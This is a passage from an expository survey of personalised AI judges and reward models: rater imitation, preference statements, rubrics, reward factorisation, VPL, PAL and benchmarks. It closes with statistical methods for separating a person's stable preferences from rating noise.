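A prompt can hold only a limited number of examples. With a few hundred, a developer can instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the rater's examples so that its weights change. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on raters who had explained every decision in writing.

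The two datasets had four raters each. In one, the raters read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the other, they scored how closely two questions paraphrased each other, from −5 to 5. Both tasks involve judging meaning rather than the quality of a chatbot's answer, but people persistently disagree about these judgments.

Chen and colleagues first checked whether the raters' explanations were distinctive. They trained a classifier to identify which of the four raters had written a given decision and explanation. On the first dataset it was right 57% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Its accuracy was limited because most of an explanation is about the sentences rather than the rater. When the researchers averaged the numerical representations of 50 explanations by the same rater, the subject matter largely cancelled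 out and accuracy rose to 96%. The raters had steady habits, such as writing at length, quoting the text, or often using words like "might" and "could".

The next step was to imitate the raters through prompting or fine-tuning. The simplest prompts contained only a label such as "Annotator 2". Others added 50 of the rater's examples, a profile that a model had written from those examples, or both. Fine-tuning trained a separate set of small add-on weights for each rater, using 250 to 300 of that person's decisions and explanations.

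Chen and colleagues then added a second round of training, which they call cross-annotator preference optimisation. It shows the model two explanations of the same item, one by the target rater (z⁺) and one by somebody else (z⁻), and teaches it to favour the first. The model minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the curve from the Bradley-Terry model, β is a constant, and r measures how much more likely the model has become to write a given text than it was before this round. Nobody treats the other person's explanation as wrong. It is only less typical of the target. On the first dataset the two raters must also have given the same verdict, so the model has to learn how the target explains a decision and can't simply learn which label she favours.

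The table shows how often a small model, Qwen3 4B, gave the same verdict as the rater it was imitating.

| Method | Sentence pairs | Paraphrase scores (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 47% | 29% |
| Written profile | 49% | 28% |
| 50 examples | 54% | 41% |
| Profile and 50 examples | 55% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 64% | 45% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference optimisation | 63% | 46% |

The profile alone had almost no effect, even though a model had written it from the same 50 examples that helped when the prompt included them in full. Summaries seem to lose the details that matter, much as persona descriptions do. Fine-tuning this model clearly worked better than any prompt. Chen and colleagues also prompted much larger models, which narrowed the gap.

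As in the PERSONAJUDGE study, a crude predictor is a useful baseline here. A judge that always gave the most common label would match roughly 52% of the verdicts on sentence pairs, about as well as Qwen3 does with 50 examples. Fine-tuned Qwen3 does much better than that, but a second model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached only 51% after fine-tuning.

Preference optimisation hardly changed the verdicts, but it made the explanations more recognisable. Chen and colleagues showed another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an imitation alongside the four raters' real explanations of the same item, and asked which rater's explanation the imitation most resembled. DeepSeek picked the intended rater 33% of the time on the sentence pairs, up from 30% after fine-tuning alone, and 56% of the time on the paraphrases, up from 51%. Two people who compared 50 samples also preferred the output produced after preference optimisation.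 A judge can therefore sound more like a rater without agreeing with her more often. This weakens any argument that infers a shared standard from similar written reasons, as the study of business-idea experts did. It could also mislead a rater into trusting a verdict because the explanation sounds like her own.

Fine-tuning also has practical limits. Someone who has just joined a service has no history of 250 explained decisions, and each new person needs a separate set of weights.

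### Turning examples into written preferences

Asking raters to explain their choices takes a long time, so it is tempting to have a model guess their reasons instead. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a judge this way in *SenseJudge*. Three annotators with different professional backgrounds compared the same 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers to real users' questions, which covered eight categories, including mathematics, code, translation and role-play. All three chose the same answer in only 49% of cases.

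For each annotator and category, the method starts with ten pairs of answers the annotator has already judged. DeepSeek-R1 takes each pair, along with the annotator's choice, and writes a short statement of what such a person seems to value. The judge then evaluates all ten pairs once per statement, following only that statement each time. The software tries every combination of statements and keeps the one whose votes best match the annotator's choices. For a new pair, the judge applies each statement in that combination and takes a majority vote.

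The selection step matters because the guesses contradict each other. Among ten statements written for mathematics, one described a user who values "thorough, methodical explanations" and another a user who prefers concise explanations to exhaustive ones. Both were plausible readings of a single choice. The selection kept only two statements, both describing a user who likes clear, efficient solutions without extra checking. But the test is weak, because ten statements can form 1,023 combinations, and with only ten pairs to score them on, several will look good by chance.

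On average, the method raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. For example, Qwen3 14B went from 66.9% to 72.8% and Llama 3.1 8B from 60.3% to 67.9%, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the models tested only without preference statements, reached 66.6%. The gains varied by task, and Qwen3 14B improved by 23 points on translation but not at all on mathematics.

Unlike PERSONAJUDGE, this study has no comparison with another annotator's preferences, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement is personal. Some of it could come from tastes that all three annotators share, or from taking a vote instead of relying on a single answer. Some may also come from greater consistency. Llama 3.1 8B picked the same answer regardless of the order in 60% of cases before and 68% after, and when a judge's choice changes with the order, it is right in only one of the two orders.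 But the two strongest Qwen models were no more consistent than before and still gained six to seven points. Li and colleagues also scored 90.6% with the method on RewardBench, a public benchmark whose labels don't represent any one person, so it evidently works for a common standard too.

A judge that gave everybody the verdict most of the three annotators prefer would agree with all three on the 491 unanimous pairs and with two of the three on the other 509. It would therefore match an individual annotator's preference 83% of the time. Every overall score in the study is well below that, so in principle a good aggregate judge could have produced all of them.

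Two of the category scores are stronger evidence that the preference statements captured individual taste. The annotators were unanimous on only 35 of the 125 code pairs, so a judge that gives everyone the same verdict on each pair can match at most 76% of their choices. Qwen2.5 14B with the preference statements scored 76.3%. For translation the limit is 80%, and Qwen3 14B scored 79.1%. To reach these scores without personal information, the models would have had to predict the majority almost perfectly, which seems unlikely. However, the other models scored well below these limits with the same method, so at best it captured individual taste some of the time.

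### Rubrics from a person's own writing

Preference statements are still rather vague. "Values structural clarity", for example, leaves the judge to decide what counts as clear. A rubric of yes-or-no criteria leaves less room for interpretation, and the person it describes could read it and cross out whatever is wrong. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such rubrics from people's own writing (Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines) rather than from their verdicts.

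A rubric-writing model reads several texts by one person and proposes criteria, each about a single feature. For a reviewer, these might be "mentions the price" or "ends with a recommendation". A second model checks every criterion against every text. In the strictest version, a criterion is kept only if all the texts meet it. A new text's score is the share of the kept criteria that it meets, so a review that meets four out of five scores 0.8.

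By itself this procedure favours criteria that nobody could fail. "Is written in sentences" fits all of a person's reviews, but it fits everyone else's too. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained the rubric writer by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and a formula rewards the better ones. For each person they took a real text that the rubric writer had not seen and several imitations of it by language models. The main part of the reward is

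Γ = product over all imitations of σ(κ · (S_own − S_imitation))

where S_own and S_imitation are the scores of the real text and of an imitation, σ is the same curve as above, and κ sets how sharply the reward responds to a difference. Take κ = 10 and a rubric that gives the real review 0.9 and two imitations 0.7 and 0.8. The factors are 0.88 and 0.73, and the reward is 0.64. If the rubric gave all three texts full marks, each factor would be 0.5 and the reward only 0.25.

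The training raised the share of Amazon reviewers for whom the same 8-billion-parameter model produced a usable rubric from 49% to 99%. When Qiu and colleagues left out the comparison with imitations and rewarded the model only for rubrics that the person's own text satisfied, every real Amazon review passed, but so did nearly every imitation.

With the full reward, 85% of people's real Reddit posts met every criterion in their rubric, compared with 77% of posts by the best imitator, a model trained on users' past posts, and 22% of posts by a model given no information about the person. The gap between real texts and the best imitations was smaller for Amazon reviews (93% and 91%) and headlines (83% and 81%). Qiu and colleagues also tried an ordinary judge, which read the same history and scored each text from 1 to 5. It did reasonably well on reviews, but it rated some generic texts above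 the person's own on Reddit, and its scores showed no clear pattern on headlines.

These rubrics can be used to check whether a text resembles what a person writes. The study doesn't show whether they can predict what she would choose, because nobody in it judged anything. Resemblance may be the right target for a service that drafts emails in the user's name, but it isn't for most other uses. For example, Farah may write two-line messages without punctuation and still want a full explanation of why limescale forms.

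Language models wrote all the imitations used in training, so a rubric could earn a high reward by detecting human writing in general, for example through abrupt endings or odd spelling, without capturing anything that distinguishes Farah from Tom. Scoring Tom's texts with Farah's rubric would show whether the rubric captures differences between them.

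## How do reward models represent individual taste?

A developer can give a prompted judge information about the rater through a persona, a list of past verdicts or a rubric. A standard reward model has no such input, because its score r(x, y) depends only on the question x and the answer y. Predicting Ines's and Farah's choices separately requires a score that also depends on the user u, written r_u(x, y). A developer could train a separate reward model for each person, but that typically takes thousands of comparisons, far more than most people will ever provide. Researchers therefore train most of the model on everyone's choices and fit only a small part of it to each person.

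### Shared features, personal weights

The simplest personal part is a short list of weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write each user's reward as a weighted sum:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 · φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK · φ_K(x, y)

Each φ is a feature, a score for one property of the answer, and is the same for every reader. Each w is a weight for how much user u cares about that property. Suppose the two answers about descaling a kettle are scored on two features, conciseness and explanation. Ines puts a weight of 0.8 on conciseness and 0.2 on explanation, and Farah does the reverse.

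| Answer | Conciseness | Explanation | Reward for Ines | Reward for Farah | Reward with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Detailed | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

The two women agree about what each answer is like, yet their rankings are reversed. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Ines has a 73% chance of picking the brief answer and Farah an 88% chance of picking the detailed one. The equal weights give a 62% chance for the detailed answer, which is wrong about Ines and too hesitant about Farah. (Whether a higher reward for Farah means a better answer is a separate question.)

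In practice, the features are learned from users' choices, which can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Training looks for features and weights that together reproduce these choices. Many different sets of features fit equally well, so a learned feature needn't match any trait that has a name. But when Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the main directions in their features, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", close to the traits they had given their simulated users. Using more than six features brought little improvement.

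The method works best if several people judge the same pairs. If each pair has only one judge, it is hard to tell whether a surprising choice reflects the person or the pair. Most public datasets, including PRISM, have only one judge per pair, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the users' missing judgments.

### Learning from a few choices

Once the features are fixed, the model has to learn only a few weights for each new user. Picking the weights that make the user's choices most likely fails badly at the start, when there are few choices to fit. Suppose Jonas has just joined and has judged one pair, choosing the brief answer. More extreme weights always fit that choice better, so the weights keep growing, and the predicted probability that he will pick the briefer answer in any pair approaches 100%.

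The remedy is a penalty for moving away from a starting point. The software picks the weights w that maximise

log P(the user's choices, given w) − (β/2) · ‖w − w̄‖²

where w̄ is the population's average weights, ‖w − w̄‖² is the squared distance from them, and β sets the strength of the pull. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Shenfeld and colleagues shrink towards zero, meaning no preference either way, but the average is often a better guess about a stranger.

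Suppose the average user weights both features at 0.5, every pair Jonas sees has the same feature scores as the kettle answers, and β is 13 (which keeps the arithmetic simple). If he keeps choosing the brief answer, his weights change like this:

| Choices so far | Weight on conciseness | Weight on explanation | Predicted chance of choosing brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 50% |
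| 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 81% |

The reason to shrink is easiest to see with scores. In the earlier example, settled opinions typically differed from the crowd's average by τ = 1 point and single scores strayed from those opinions by σ = 1.5, so the crowd's average was a better estimate than one score. A mixture of the two is better still. With n scores whose errors are independent, the best mixture starts at the crowd's average and moves towards the person's own mean by the fraction

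nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

The mixture gives the person's own mean 31% of the weight with one score, 69% with five and 90% with twenty. With one score, the expected squared error is 0.69 for the mixture, 1.00 for the crowd's average and 2.25 for the score alone. With twenty, the person's own mean is nearly as accurate as the mixture (0.11 against 0.10), so shrinkage hardly matters.

These figures are averages over people, and shrinkage works less well for people with unusual tastes. If someone's settled opinion differs from the crowd's by three points, the mixture has an expected squared error of about 4.5 after one score, twice that of using the score alone. So a new user with a rare taste gets the poorest predictions until the system has seen more of their choices.

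A system can speed this up by choosing which pairs to ask about. A pair that everyone judges alike reveals nothing about Jonas's taste, so Shenfeld and colleagues pick the pair whose predicted result varies most across the weights that are still plausible. With this method, 15 answers were more useful than 40 answers to random questions.

They also tested their system on 28 volunteers, each of whom compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. The other 15 pairs each contained GPT-4o's default answer and a version tailored to those weights. Volunteers preferred the tailored answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). This is encouraging because the features came entirely from simulated users. But the study didn't compare these answers with ones tailored to a different volunteer, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people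 would like.

### A hidden variable for each user

In variational preference learning, or VPL, the personal part is a list of numbers with no fixed role. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, call this list z and write the reward as r(x, y, z). Since nobody observes z, a second network, the encoder, reads some of a user's past comparisons and estimates it. The estimate is a probability distribution, which should be wide if the comparisons say little about the user. Training minimises

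loss = −log P(the user's choices, given z) + KL(estimated distribution of z ‖ prior)

averaged over values of z drawn from the estimate. The prior is a distribution shared by all users, and KL measures how far the estimate has moved from it. The second term is therefore another form of shrinkage. Unlike the weighted sum, the reward can depend on z in complicated ways, so a user could like detail in answers about medicine and dislike it in answers about kettles.

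Comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward, so one user's rewards can range far more widely than another's. This causes trouble when a developer trains a system on many users' rewards at once. To solve this, Poddar and colleagues replace an answer's raw reward with its average probability of beating other answers in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

The tests of variational preference learning (VPL) used simulated users. In one dataset, two users ranked four kinds of pet, agreeing on the best and worst but not on the middle two. On the pairs where they disagreed, VPL was right 100% of the time and a single reward model for both users was right 63% of the time. In another dataset, one user always chose the more helpful answer and the other always chose the more honest one, and only pairs on which they disagreed were kept. VPL scored 75% and the single model 50%. With four such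 users, the scores were 61% and 53%. These tests show that VPL's encoder can distinguish a few sharply different types of user, but real people seldom follow one rule so strictly.

### Ideal points and mixtures

A weighted sum has an awkward property: if a user likes a feature, more of it is always better. Tom may want more than two sentences about limescale but fewer than six paragraphs. An ideal-point model can represent this. It places answers on a map and puts each user at the spot where their perfect answer would be. *PAL*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), builds on this idea, which dates from 1950. In simplified form, the reward is

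r_u(x, y) = −(distance from the answer to a_u)²

where a_u is the user's ideal point. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects PAL with political science and psychometrics, where researchers have long used such maps to describe differences between people.

Locating every user separately on a map with hundreds of dimensions would take too many comparisons. PAL therefore learns K prototype points, p_1 to p_K, from everybody's data and treats each user as a mixture of them:

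a_u = w_u1 · p_1 + … + w_uK · p_K

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. PAL has to learn only these K weights for a new user. Chen and colleagues prove that, given enough other users, the number of comparisons needed per person grows roughly with K, not with the size of the map. Before the user has made any choices, PAL can start from the average of the known users. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point change with the question.

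The mixture also limits which tastes the model can represent. If every prototype scores answers of at least three paragraphs above shorter ones, every mixture of them will too, however many times Ines picks a two-sentence answer. More data about her won't help unless the developer adds a prototype.

On a dataset of summaries where a majority of users always preferred the longer one and a minority the shorter one, PAL predicted new users' preferences with 92% accuracy after ten comparisons from each, compared with 55% for the best earlier method. But the dataset's builders had assigned those preferences by rule. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's real choices between AI-generated images, PAL could beat the previous best model even with a single prototype, which leaves no room for personal taste. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because of how the data was collected. They argue that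 when raters are given a strict rubric, their choices mostly reflect the rubric.

### Storing taste in a persona or a soft prompt

Weights and latent variables are hard for a user to inspect. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, store the user's taste as text instead, starting from only 5 to 15 past choices and no demographic details. Their method, SynthesizeMe, has three steps:

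1. A language model reads a past pair, guesses which answer the user chose and explains why. The software discards wrong guesses. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the explanations that best help to predict some choices it has held back.
2. The model turns these explanations into a short persona.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the software tries ten sets of worked examples and again keeps the one that predicts the held-back choices best.

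The checks are needed because a user's choice doesn't show why they made it. But the checks are weak, since a user with seven recorded pairs has only a few that can be held back for testing, and a random guess between two answers is right half the time.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM, keeping only pairs on which five AI judges tended to disagree. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, accuracy on the Chatbot Arena users rose from 54% without personal information to 62% with the persona and the examples, each with a margin of error of about four points. The persona alone gave 59% and the examples alone 55%. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the examples alone raised accuracy from 57% to 62%, and adding the persona made no difference, so a strong model may learn more from the choices themselves than from a summary of them. On PRISM the gains were only two to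 three points.

A soft prompt is a more compact way to store a rating policy, though people can't read it. It is a few learned vectors that the software places before the judge's ordinary input, as if they were extra words, while the model itself stays unchanged. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, used 32 vectors for each of three criteria: bias, toxicity and personalisation. With them, Qwen 3.5 9B matched human ratings of shop chatbots more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did. It did just as well after the researchers deleted the written rubric, so the vectors had stored the scoring task itself. But the target was the rounded mean of three annotators' ratings, on 9,615 chatbot replies. The study therefore shows that a soft prompt can hold a group's policy, but not that it can hold Farah's or learn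 it from the few dozen ratings she might give.

### Simulated users and real ones

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated users, because real people rarely judge enough pairs. *PersonalLLM*, by Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), is a widely used source of them. It contains 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from strong models of the time, and scores for every answer from ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a random set of weights on those ten models:

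R_i(x, y) = w_i1 · RM_1(x, y) + … + w_i10 · RM_10(x, y)

The setting α controls how much the users differ. When α is small, each user closely follows one or two of the ten models. As α grows, the weights even out and the users' tastes converge.

These simulated users disagree with each other more than language models do when told to play different people. Among 1,000 simulated users, the most popular answer won a majority on only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues gave a reward model 1,000 persona descriptions instead, it did so on nearly 90%. Zollo and colleagues don't present their simulated users as realistic. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that has driven progress in computer vision although it is artificial in places.

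The comparison is only partly fair, because PersonalLLM builds each simulated user as a weighted sum of shared rewards. Reward factorisation assumes exactly this structure, so the benchmark can't show whether the assumption holds for people. The simulated users also never contradict themselves. And all ten reward models were trained on pooled preferences, so a taste that pooling erased may be missing from all of them.

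Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, tested several methods on simulated and real users. Their own method, VRF, combines weighted features with VPL's idea of estimating a distribution for each user, and pulls that distribution towards patterns shared by the population. It also makes more cautious predictions when the features a user cares about favour different answers. In the kettle example, the brief answer scores 2 higher on conciseness and 3 lower on explanation. With Ines's weights, these gaps have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. VRF divides the mean by √(1 + π · variance/8), here 1.6, which lowers the predicted chance that she picks the brief answer from 73% to 65%.

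The table shows how often each method predicted the user's choice, averaged over users in the training data and new users. All the methods used a small model, Qwen3 0.6B. LoRe is another method based on weighted features.

| Method | PersonalLLM (most diverse setting) | PRISM (real people) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 90.4% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 60.0% |
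| VRF | 95.3% | 61.8% |

The single reward model beat VPL, PAL and LoRe on the simulated users, even in the setting meant to make the users differ most. Its 90% accuracy was possible only if those users agreed on most of the test pairs. On real people, the best personalised method beat the single model by 1.7 points. VRF improved the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy. On PRISM, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency fell from 8.4 points to 2.7, so the probabilities better reflected how often the model was right.

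Lee and colleagues also show that, without enough shrinkage, a model can predict new users' preferences less accurately than those of users in its training data. Shenfeld and colleagues' method was right 94% of the time about PersonalLLM users in its training data but only 81% about new ones, whereas VRF scored about 95% on both. Shenfeld and colleagues' method also did worse than VPL and PAL on new users, although in their own tests with simulated users, they had found it better than both after ten answers. The two studies used different data and measures, and in each the newly proposed method did best, so it is too early to say which formula suits people best.

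### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test meant to measure personal taste more directly. It builds on LaMP-QA, a collection of people's questions, each with a list of what the asker wanted covered. For every question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the list, which counts as chosen, and another that deliberately avoided it, which counts as rejected. This produced 2,830 pairs on arts, lifestyle and society. Five annotators split the rating of the answers between them, and the team rewrote those that fell short.

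Gemini 3 Flash got the highest score on the benchmark, 75.94% on the lifestyle questions, and scored 72% on arts and 76% on society. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that today's models struggle with personalisation. But in this test the models saw only the question and the two answers, and nothing about the user. If the answers differed only in how well they matched personal preference, the models should have scored about 50%. A judge would score about 76% if it used general clues to pick the right answer in about half of the pairs and guessed on the rest.

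The annotators' ratings, from 1 to 5, suggest where such clues come from. The ranges cover the three subject areas.

| Criterion | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the user's list | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The answers differ by far the most in how well they suit the user, but the rejected ones were also worse on every general criterion in every subject, by 0.27 to 0.67 points. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the answers differ "exclusively" in fit. The wider gap is unsurprising, since an answer that avoids what the asker wanted will often be less relevant and less helpful to anyone. Ma and colleagues explain the high scores by an overlap between personal wishes and common sense. In their example, the asker wanted advice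 on talking to a supervisor, and most readers would reject the answer that drifted into technical detail, even without knowing who had asked.

Two checks ruled out some cruder shortcuts. Paraphrasing all the answers hardly changed the reward models' accuracy, and simple classifiers that saw only style were right at most 65% of the time. Gemini scored 98% to 99% when given the user's actual list, so the labels follow the lists closely. But a list records what someone wanted from one question, which isn't the same as a lasting taste. Each user contributes only one question, so the benchmark can't test whether a model has learned a preference that carries over to other questions. The askers also never chose between the answers. Other people judged how well the answers matched the lists, which makes this third-person evaluation.

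Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned the personalised methods on Chatbot Arena data and tested them with and without a user profile. The figures below are averages over the three subjects.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, no profile | Llama 3.2 3B, profile | Llama 3.1 8B, no profile | Llama 3.1 8B, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 70% | 69% | 59% | 61% |
| VPL | 55% | 56% | 64% | 67% |
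| PAL | 59% | 53% | 50% | 55% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69% | 67% | 60% | 60% |

The smaller single reward model without a profile had the best result. But the comparison isn't fair to VPL or PAL, which need several choices from each user. Ma and colleagues had only one question per person, so they had to rebuild both to work from a written profile. Profiles also need some interpretation. Adding a raw history of past questions made existing reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to turn that history into criteria for the current question raised accuracy again, often above its original level.

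A benchmark is most useful if it identifies the reward models that produce better answers. Ma and colleagues ran two tests of this with six reward models, none of them personalised. In the first, best-of-N selection, a small chatbot wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. In the second, PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained the chatbot to earn higher rewards. Another language model then checked the answers from both tests against the users' lists. The benchmark's ranking of the six reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-N ranking and 0.37 with the PPO ranking. The correlations for two older personalised test sets were 0.14 or lower.

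With six models, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Ma and colleagues point out that each model's accuracy rests on roughly a thousand pairs per subject, but this only makes the individual scores more precise, and the correlation is still calculated from six models. Their benchmark also had an advantage over the older test sets, because the final check used the benchmark's own questions and lists. It picked out the best reward model in both tests, but the model it ranked last, InternLM2 1.8B, came second in both.

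## How can a considered preference be told from a mistake?

Ines gave the brief answer about descaling a kettle 8 out of 10, while Tom gave it 5 and Farah gave it 6. A personalised judge should copy that difference if it reflects what Ines wants from an answer and ignore it if she was tired or clicked the wrong number, but her score alone doesn't show which was the case.

### The parts of a rating

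Statisticians handle this problem by splitting a rating into parts:

score = overall mean + item effect + leniency + stable preference + error

The item effect is how far above or below average people in general rate the answer. Leniency raises or lowers all of the rater's scores. The stable preference is the rater's lasting difference from other people on this particular answer, and the error affects only one occasion. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheme for human labelling in general, with an extra term for items that are hard for everyone.

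The six scores in the kettle example have a mean of 6.83. The brief answer averages 0.5 below that, and Ines's scores average 0.17 above it, so the mean, the item effect and her leniency together predict a score of 6.5. She gave the answer 8. The remaining 1.5 points are her stable preference plus her error, and any two numbers that add up to 1.5 fit equally well. She might like the answer 1.5 points more than other people do, or she might have no special liking for it and have scored it too high by mistake.

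More raters and items would improve the estimates of the item effect and of Ines's leniency, but they wouldn't separate the 1.5 into preference and error, because each new combination of rater and item adds an unknown amount of both. A personalised judge can partly solve this by looking for patterns across items. If Ines's leftover points are positive for dozens of short answers and negative for dozens of long ones, chance is a poor explanation. But this only reveals preferences that follow a pattern the judge can detect. If she likes one answer for a reason that applies to no other, the judge can't distinguish that preference from error.

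Having people rate the same answer twice separates preference from error, because the preference stays the same while the error changes. Suppose raters' leftover points have a variance of 0.45 in a single round. They rate everything again, and the squared difference between a person's two ratings of an item averages 0.50. Stable preference cancels out of that difference, leaving two errors, so the error variance is half of 0.50, or 0.25. The remaining 0.20 of the original variance is stable preference.

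The reliability of the personal signal is the share of its variance that comes from stable preference. For n ratings of the same item, it equals the shrinkage fraction from the reward models above, with τ² = 0.20 and σ² = 0.25:

reliability = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.25/n)

With one rating per item, only 44% of what looks like individual taste in this group is consistent, and the rest is noise. The consistent share rises to 62% with two ratings and 76% with four. But four ratings take four times the work, and people who remember their earlier score may just repeat it.

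### Choosing again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat the kind of choice that personalised judges have to predict. The study's 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one answer drew on stored memories about the participant and the other didn't. Participants used a five-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

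| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Slight preferences were barely more repeatable than coin tosses, which would match half the time. The 95% confidence interval for slight preferences, based on only 29 pairs, runs from about 41% to 75%, and the interval for strong preferences runs from about 60% to 84%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 75 pairs as independent although ten people judged them all. Strong preferences are plausibly steadier, but a gap of this size could still be due to chance.

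The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 pairs. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves out the close calls, where it is hardest to know what a person wants.

### The accuracy ceiling

If people don't always repeat their own choices, a judge can't always match them, however well it knows them. Retest agreement gives an estimate of the limit. Let c be the chance that a rater's recorded choice is the answer she really prefers. Her two choices agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the retest agreement a is

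a = c² + (1 − c)²

Solving for c, and taking the solution above one half, gives

c = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

A judge that always identified the rater's real preference would match only a share c of her recorded choices, because it couldn't predict her errors. This share is the accuracy ceiling, and with the study's figures it is about 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones.

The ceiling is higher than the retest agreement because either of two recorded choices can be a mistake, whereas a perfect judge is compared with only one. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, which the researchers describe as approaching the participants' consistency of 73.9%. But with a ceiling of 85%, the model could still improve by about 12 points. Some of that gain might come from fitting the model to individuals, since it used the same weights for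 everybody and learned them from other participants.

But the formula rests on strong assumptions. The rater must have a preferred side that stays the same, her errors on the two occasions must be independent, and she must be equally likely to err on every pair. The last assumption is hard to believe. A rater who is certain about 48% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest would have a retest agreement of 74%, and even a perfect judge would match only 74% of her choices, since nobody can predict the coin. In general, if errors are independent but more common on some pairs than on others, the true ceiling lies between the retest agreement and the formula's result. For the strong preferences, that range is 74% to 85%, so the researchers' comparison is the most flattering one that could still be correct.

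The estimate depends on other assumptions too. The ceiling looks too high if participants remember their first choices and repeat them, and too low if they change their minds for good reasons, because then neither choice was a mistake. The study also counts a switch from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a failure to repeat, although it's a smaller change than switching sides. And because the sample is small, the range is wide. If the retest agreement could be anywhere from 60% to 84%, the formula gives a ceiling of 72% to 91%, and the reward model could be at the ceiling or almost 20 points below it. Still, most studies of personalised judges can't offer even a rough ceiling, and PERSONAJUDGE's raters, for instance, never judged a pair twice.

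### How steady people are on other tasks

Researchers in language technology seldom ask the same person to judge the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers in the field and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves, more than half of them about machine translation. Many of the 56 repeated items within a single session, when people may still remember their answers. Two compared different intervals, and both found that consistency fell as the gap grew.

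Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test with a gap of two weeks. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 texts on each of four tasks.

| Task | Agreement with other people | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
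| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Earlier annotators had disagreed about these texts, so the rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary material. People agreed with themselves more than with each other on every task, as one would expect if each had some stable views or habits. But the gap averaged only 7.5 points, and most of the inconsistency would remain if everyone were a copy of the same person. The widest gap, 14 points, was on whether one sentence follows from another, which most people would call a question of logic.

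Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to sort individual texts. They would class a text as subjective if people disagreed with each other but stuck to their own answers, and as ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled if people also contradicted themselves. To check this, two researchers read the texts and marked each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks had no significant relation to the agreement figures, so there is no evidence yet that the sorting method works. The two researchers also had trouble agreeing with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, so the test may have failed because nobody can reliably recognise subjectivity by reading.

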